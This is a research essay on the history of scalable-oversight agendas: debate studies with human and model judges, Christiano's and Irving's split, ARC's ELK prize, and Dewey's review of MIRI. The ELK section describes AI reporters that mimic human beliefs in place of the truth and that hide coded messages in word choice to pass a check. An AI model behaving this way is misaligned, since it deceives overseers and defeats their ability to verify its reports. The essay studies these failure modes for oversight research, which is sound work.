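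Greater skill in the system being supervised may also offset the advantage. Elasky and colleagues cite Engels and colleagues (2025), who compared four games in which a weaker system supervises a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill, but success fell in all four as the stronger system improved.

### Human judges again

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) returned to human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, with three turns each and about 100 words per turn. Participants chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterward. The study collected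 507 human judgments, and each participant judged only one debate.

| Judge | What the judge saw | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person | A single model arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Several people, with a weighted vote | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

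Debate helped people while a single persuasive model did not, and this is the comparison that matters most for today's training methods. But the people who read debates began well below chance. Random guessing would have brought them up to 50%, so the 16-point improvement probably overstates what they learned. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but a difference that size could easily be chance in a sample this small.

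The models' results were mixed. Groups of model judges did no better than single ones. In groups made up of copies of one model, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one. This is a poor sign for companies that want models to take over the judging, although Kenton and colleagues got good results from a model judge in mathematics.

Both 57.6% and 65.3% are well below the standard Barnes and her colleagues set in 2019, which was for judges to be right more than 90% of the time. In her 2025 exchange with Irving, Barnes argued for returning to a similar standard, with trained judges who study each debate closely. She worried that researchers who only try to beat a baseline need large numbers of cheap, shallow debates to show a significant difference. Irving said he had been telling Pfau much the same thing. By that standard, the new studies are encouraging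 about critics but provide little evidence about whether debate is safe to rely on, and none of them involved an attempt to produce obfuscated arguments.

### Why the branches parted

The best explanation is that Christiano and Irving held methods to different standards. Christiano looked for another method when he found a plausible story of how one could fail, while Irving treated a failure as a fault to locate and repair. Irving still told 80,000 Hours in 2026, "We don't have a good solution to this problem." He said this applied to amplification and other forms of scalable oversight too, but he kept working on the problem.

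This fits what each of them did, but "worst case" against "good enough in practice" overstates the contrast. Irving's theorem covers every strategy a dishonest prover might use, provided its assumptions hold, and Resolution wants reasons for confidence before anyone trains a superintelligent system. It faults the big AI companies for relying on experiments that may not predict what happens later. Its research interests also include the explanations of neural networks that ARC works on. Irving has moved toward Christiano's demand for an argument on paper, but he has not accepted that a single failure story should end work on a method.

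Differences in skill don't explain the split well. Christiano was a theorist, but so were the people who worked out theoretical fixes for debate. Skills and equipment do explain the form the work took. Google DeepMind and Anthropic had strong models to train and could run debates between them, while ARC began as a tiny nonprofit whose founder wanted to do theory. A company with a product also has good reason to prefer a method it can use on its next model.

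Irving's employers explain less about his choices, since he kept pursuing debate at two AI companies, a government institute and a nonprofit. Barnes's choices are harder to explain. She had stopped working on debate by April 2021, yet in 2025 she asked for better experiments. Evidently a researcher could leave debate without deciding that one failure story was fatal to it. The published record doesn't show how much she left because of the negative result and how much because she wanted to do other work.

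The funding came too late to have caused the split, because Christiano had left for ARC years earlier. AISI's alignment team ran a £30 million research program and offered grants of up to £200,000, and Resolution hopes to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million. This money may help explain why so much work on debate has appeared since 2025, as may the fact that language models can now write a competent critique. They could not in 2021, so anyone who wanted to test debate had to wait, but Christiano could reject it by argument without a test.

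## How much does criticism of a whole research agenda accomplish?

Criticism of a research agenda's central assumptions rarely makes its proponents give it up, at least judging by two well-documented cases from alignment: the work on amplification and debate, and MIRI's work on the theory of ideal agents. But critics can have other effects, some of them much harder to see than a public change of mind.

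### Five kinds of influence

Each kind of influence should leave different evidence behind:

| What the critic achieves | Evidence to look for | What happened with amplification and debate |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a proponent's mind | The proponent says so, or drops the work soon afterward | Christiano named no critic when he explained his change of direction |
| Supplies a precise hard case | The proponent keeps using the example, ideally with credit | Christiano credited Dai with the translation example and still discussed it in 2021 |
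| Prompts an experiment | Someone designs a test of the disputed point after the objection | Christiano wanted such tests before Yudkowsky's critique |
| Steers newcomers or funders | Grants, hires and new projects move elsewhere | Yudkowsky urged funders to support Christiano |
| Raises the standard of proof | Researchers start to answer the objection in advance | The worst-case method resembles one Yudkowsky had described in 2015 |

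The most direct way to check whether criticism changed Christiano's mind is to ask him. In the 2021 question thread, a reader asked him who the best critic of his alignment research was and what that critic had been right about. He doesn't seem to have answered, though he replied to many other questions there.

Two of his other answers come close to the subject. When asked for the most important thing alignment researchers had learned in ten years, leaving out his own ideas, he chose the arguments about learned optimizers, which say that training may produce a system that pursues some goal, and that the system can do well in training whatever that goal is. That answer credits other researchers, but the arguments aren't an objection to amplification in particular. When asked which of his own work he was proudest of, he included getting a clear picture of amplification's limits.

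His silence about critics is only weak evidence that he had learned little from them, because the thread had 144 comments, he had promised to answer questions for only about a day, and naming a best critic means ranking one's friends and colleagues.

### The ELK prize

The contest for solutions to ELK was the program's most open invitation to outsiders. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered $5,000 to $50,000 for new ways to train an honest reporter. *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists nine features of a world in which every method ARC knew of would fail. In that world, for example, translating the AI's picture of events into human terms can be arbitrarily complicated, and there may be no way to reveal successful tampering after it happens. An entry had to work in a world with all nine features or show that some of them were impossible or inconsistent.

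The rules therefore let entrants challenge some of ARC's assumptions, but only within the worst-case method. ARC conceded that such failures might never come up in practice, but someone who thought they were too unlikely to matter could not submit that objection as an entry. ARC also wanted the contest to help people understand how it did research, so the contest was partly a recruiting and teaching exercise.

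Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 that ARC had reserved for a proposal that it had not considered and that either looked promising enough or would take a new idea to break.

ARC wrote that several entries contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples it hadn't seen before. But most explored approaches ARC had already considered, and it had underestimated how much the entrants would converge. It grouped the winning ideas into six strategies, and 16 of the 29 entries it named under them used the same strategy.

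That strategy was to reward the reporter for answers that help a second AI with a task such as guessing the predictor's internal state. A reporter that only works out what people would believe passes on nothing about what really happened, so an honest reporter should be more helpful. But the two AIs could use the answers as a code. A reporter that chooses between "the diamond is safe" and "the diamond is secure" sends one bit without changing the meaning, and 20 such choices can distinguish more than a million messages.

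Entrants tried to stop the reporter from hiding a message in its answers by removing differences in wording and requiring the answers to be consistent with each other. ARC replied that the reporter could still hide its message in details that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Trainers can avoid questions that irrelevant, but where tampering is possible, some relevant details will be just as hard to check. ARC considered its reply to rest on a substantial extra assumption about how badly things could go, and gave prizes to the entries that had forced it to make that assumption.

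Sam Marks, who received $20,000 in the first round according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, proposed penalizing a reporter whose answers jump when the world has barely changed. Suppose a robber repeatedly puts a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera, taking half as long each time, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames of the video. An honest reporter describes the ninth and tenth attempts almost identically, while one that copies what viewers believe switches from "stolen" to "safe". ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its description of the world as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes the stored text but may greatly change the world it describes, so the honest reporter's answers would jump too.

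Many entrants suggested using AI assistants or debates to expose a dishonest reporter, which amounted to bringing back the old program. ARC answered that its report had already dealt with such proposals. To reopen the question, someone would need a new argument that imitating people who are so well advised by AI assistants or debates is too complicated for a model to learn.

The contest had little visible effect on ARC's direction. The idea ARC pursued most seriously afterward came from an appendix it had written before the contest opened. Later in 2022, ARC released a paper on the presumption of independence, which means treating two quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection. ARC was still working on the same problem, ELK, and described formalizing this presumption as central to its approach.

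The effect on people may have been larger. Jacob Hilton, for example, won awards in the first round and later joined ARC. But he had already worked on alignment at OpenAI and might have joined anyway.

The contest is fairly good evidence that capable people who spend a few weeks on a well-defined problem will mostly repeat ideas its specialists have already had. It is much weaker evidence about criticism of a whole agenda, because ARC was paying for answers to its own question, and someone with a strong argument for asking a different question would have had little reason to enter.

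### Dewey's review of MIRI

MIRI faced a more direct challenge. Its work on "highly reliable agent design" aimed at a complete, principled theory of how an AI system should reason and make decisions, including how it should handle uncertainty about calculations it doesn't have time to finish. In July 2017, Daniel Dewey, the head of technical AI safety work at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, assessed this research in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*.

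Dewey and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for the research. None of the versions captured MIRI's views well or persuaded them, so he used a simple one: if developers have no satisfying account of how an AI system should reason, they will make mistakes designing it, and even small mistakes in a very powerful system could be catastrophic.

Dewey agreed with much of this but doubted that MIRI's theory would help. He knew of no complete theory of this kind that anyone had used to fix or design a real AI system, and he thought early advanced systems would probably not be understandable in MIRI's terms. The research also had few strong supporters among AI researchers. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own advisers to review five of MIRI's papers, and the responses were mostly discouraging. Dewey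 gave the research about a 20% chance of helping significantly if it reached maturity and little other alignment work took place.

Dewey then halved this to 10% because he saw a more promising alternative in training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. If that worked, MIRI's theory would have little to add. He based his view of the alternative heavily on Christiano's writing.

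In the comments, Dai worried that Christiano's approach looked better only because fewer people had criticized it. He estimated that it had received at most a tenth as much online discussion as MIRI's. Several people, including some at MIRI, had apparently examined it without writing down their objections. Christiano replied that his approach was more concrete, since he was already writing code for it, and therefore easier to criticize. He also expected its problems to come up in MIRI's approach eventually.

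Dai's warning turned out to be a good one. Dewey had written that significant problems with learning to reason from people would make him more hopeful about MIRI's research and more pessimistic about alignment in general. His case against MIRI's research therefore depended partly on how little anyone had tested learning to reason from people. Christiano later said that within a year he had doubts about that approach that Dewey would have wanted to know about.

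Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, called Dewey's version of the argument a decent summary and defended it. He compared the mistakes he had in mind to an early 1970s decision about how the programming language C should mark the end of a piece of text, which was still causing security holes decades later. He also clarified that he wasn't claiming every serious flaw would lead to disaster, since he expected a seriously flawed AI design usually to fail outright or to go wrong in ways its developers could easily see.

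Dewey found some of this helpful and asked for examples. The exchange made the disagreement clearer, but people were still working out the case for MIRI's research three years later. *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (2020) lists several possible reasons for making this research the main priority in alignment and tries to identify the underlying disagreement between supporters and skeptics.

The review did not reduce MIRI's funding either. Dewey was ambivalent about helping MIRI grow, but he wanted some of the work to continue because few other funders would support it. In October 2017, Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years, after giving it $500,000 the year before. It was still skeptical of the research as a whole, but it cited a respected machine learning researcher's very positive review of one MIRI paper. That one favorable opinion seems to have outweighed many reservations,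 perhaps because Open Philanthropy was willing to fund work with only a modest chance of a large benefit.

MIRI eventually changed its strategy. In November 2018 it announced new lines of research that it had begun in 2017 and would mostly keep private. At the end of 2020 it reported that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in that work to keep it as their main effort. In January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

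Dewey had thought MIRI's theory especially unlikely to help if advanced AI arrived soon and resembled the machine learning of 2017, so his doubts fit what happened rather well. But MIRI made the last change more than six years after the review, and attributed it to its own slow progress and the speed of AI development. An outside critic can therefore be largely right about an agenda and still have little to do with its end.

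### What larger fields show

Psychology offers a simple test of whether researchers respond to criticism, because teams have repeated many of its experiments. Paul von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, tracked citations of 98 papers from 2008 that a large project had tried to replicate, with results published in 2015. A failed replication reduced later citations of the original paper by only 5 to 9% compared with a successful one, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited the attempt to replicate it.

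Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy reached a similar conclusion in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2021), using replication projects in psychology, economics and general science journals. Findings that failed to replicate already had more citations than those that replicated, and the gap did not shrink after the failures became public. Only 12% of later citations of the failed findings acknowledged the failure.

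Many of those citing authors may never have seen the replications. Alignment researchers have less excuse for missing objections, which appear directly under a forum post, so criticism should spread more easily among them than among psychologists. But criticism of an agenda is less conclusive than a failed replication. Someone who repeats an experiment can report a different result, whereas a critic of an agenda usually predicts that the work won't succeed. Nobody can check that prediction for years, and in the meantime a proponent can reasonably expect the work to succeed.

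Citations also measure what followers do, but a field may change more through who enters it. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin compared the specialties of 452 eminent life scientists who died prematurely with similar specialties whose leading scientist was still alive. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published less in the specialty, while other researchers published 8.6% more on average. These newcomers drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that outsiders seem reluctant to challenge a field's leader while that person is alive.

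Christiano raised a related concern in the 2021 thread, when someone asked him to imagine that his research had turned out to be bad for the world and to explain why. The most plausible reason he listed was that he had crowded out people who would have done better work. People might feel they had to engage with his writing to be taken seriously, or his claim to an idea might discourage others from developing it. If so, the people best placed to criticize his agenda may have contributed to it instead or stayed away.

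Azoulay's method can't test this in alignment. Christiano stopped working on amplification and debate but remained one of the best-known people in the field, and Irving kept leading work on debate. The field is also too small. If researchers published 30 papers a year on a subject, an 8.6% increase would be fewer than three papers, and better language models alone could easily account for that.

### Why influence is hard to trace

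Two agendas are too few to support a general rule, and they aren't independent. Dai and Christiano commented on Dewey's review of MIRI, Yudkowsky of MIRI criticized Christiano, and Dewey judged MIRI partly by what he thought of Christiano's work.

Much of the argument also took place in private. In 2021 Christiano said there was a big gap between the ideas he had written up and those he wanted to write up. Outside critics could respond only to what he had written up, while his colleagues could also hear the unwritten ideas in conversation. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* notes that many of his disagreements with MIRI were still messy and that nobody had made them precise. People who can't state exactly what they disagree about will also have trouble saying later which objection changed their minds.

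A recent dispute about MIRI shows why memory is a poor substitute for documents. In the comments on *What just happened* (2026), a retrospective on the field, Dai wrote that in 2016 MIRI was still planning to build a self-improving AI with a small team. When someone asked for a source, Dai cited a plan from around 2013 and something a former MIRI employee had told him privately, and said he couldn't remember or find a clear retraction of the plan. He may be right, but a reader can't tell from this what MIRI's leaders intended in 2016. Christiano's date for his own change of mind also rests on memory.

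Whether an objection came from outside often depends on how one defines an outsider. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, would have won $15,000 in the first round of the ELK contest but was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board. Barnes shared a winning entry, and Abram Demski of MIRI had another. When people like these exchange ideas for years, an objection may have more than one author.

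Christiano and Dai also watched the same technology develop. If both became more impressed by how much neural networks learn from data, they could have reached similar doubts about amplification without either persuading the other.

### More influence than it seems, or less?

Critics may have mattered more than anyone can now show, because the most successful criticism is easy to forget. A researcher who takes an objection seriously may work on it for years and end up with a version that feels like their own. People also seldom remember who first told them something that now seems obvious. In the 2021 thread, Christiano said that some steps in his theoretical work had been really hard for him at the time but that basically all of them now felt obvious.

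We can trace the influence of Dai's translation example only because Christiano credited it in a post and Shah happened to ask about it years later. Yudkowsky pressed his objections in two long conversations, and Dai asked questions over several years, so they probably influenced the program in other ways too. Critics may also have discouraged some people from joining the program, but that would be hard to trace because researchers don't publish lists of projects they decided not to start.

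On the other hand, ARC's contest suggests that good researchers who think hard about the same problem tend to reach the same ideas, so Christiano might have found the critics' objections on his own. He had published an example much like Yudkowsky's best-known one well before the critique. He also thought other approaches faced most of the same difficulties, and an objection that applies to every approach is no reason to switch. MIRI had even more reason to listen to Dewey, who worked for one of its funders, but it kept its position.

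The evidence that outside criticism had less influence is stronger when the critic gave an overall verdict. Dewey told MIRI he was unconvinced by giving an estimate of 10%, but this didn't give Soares a problem to solve, whereas Dai gave Christiano one with his translation example. Christiano would probably have found something similar eventually, because he regularly looked for cases that would break his own methods. But he already had Dai's example in 2016, when he was most optimistic about amplification and had the least reason to look for one.
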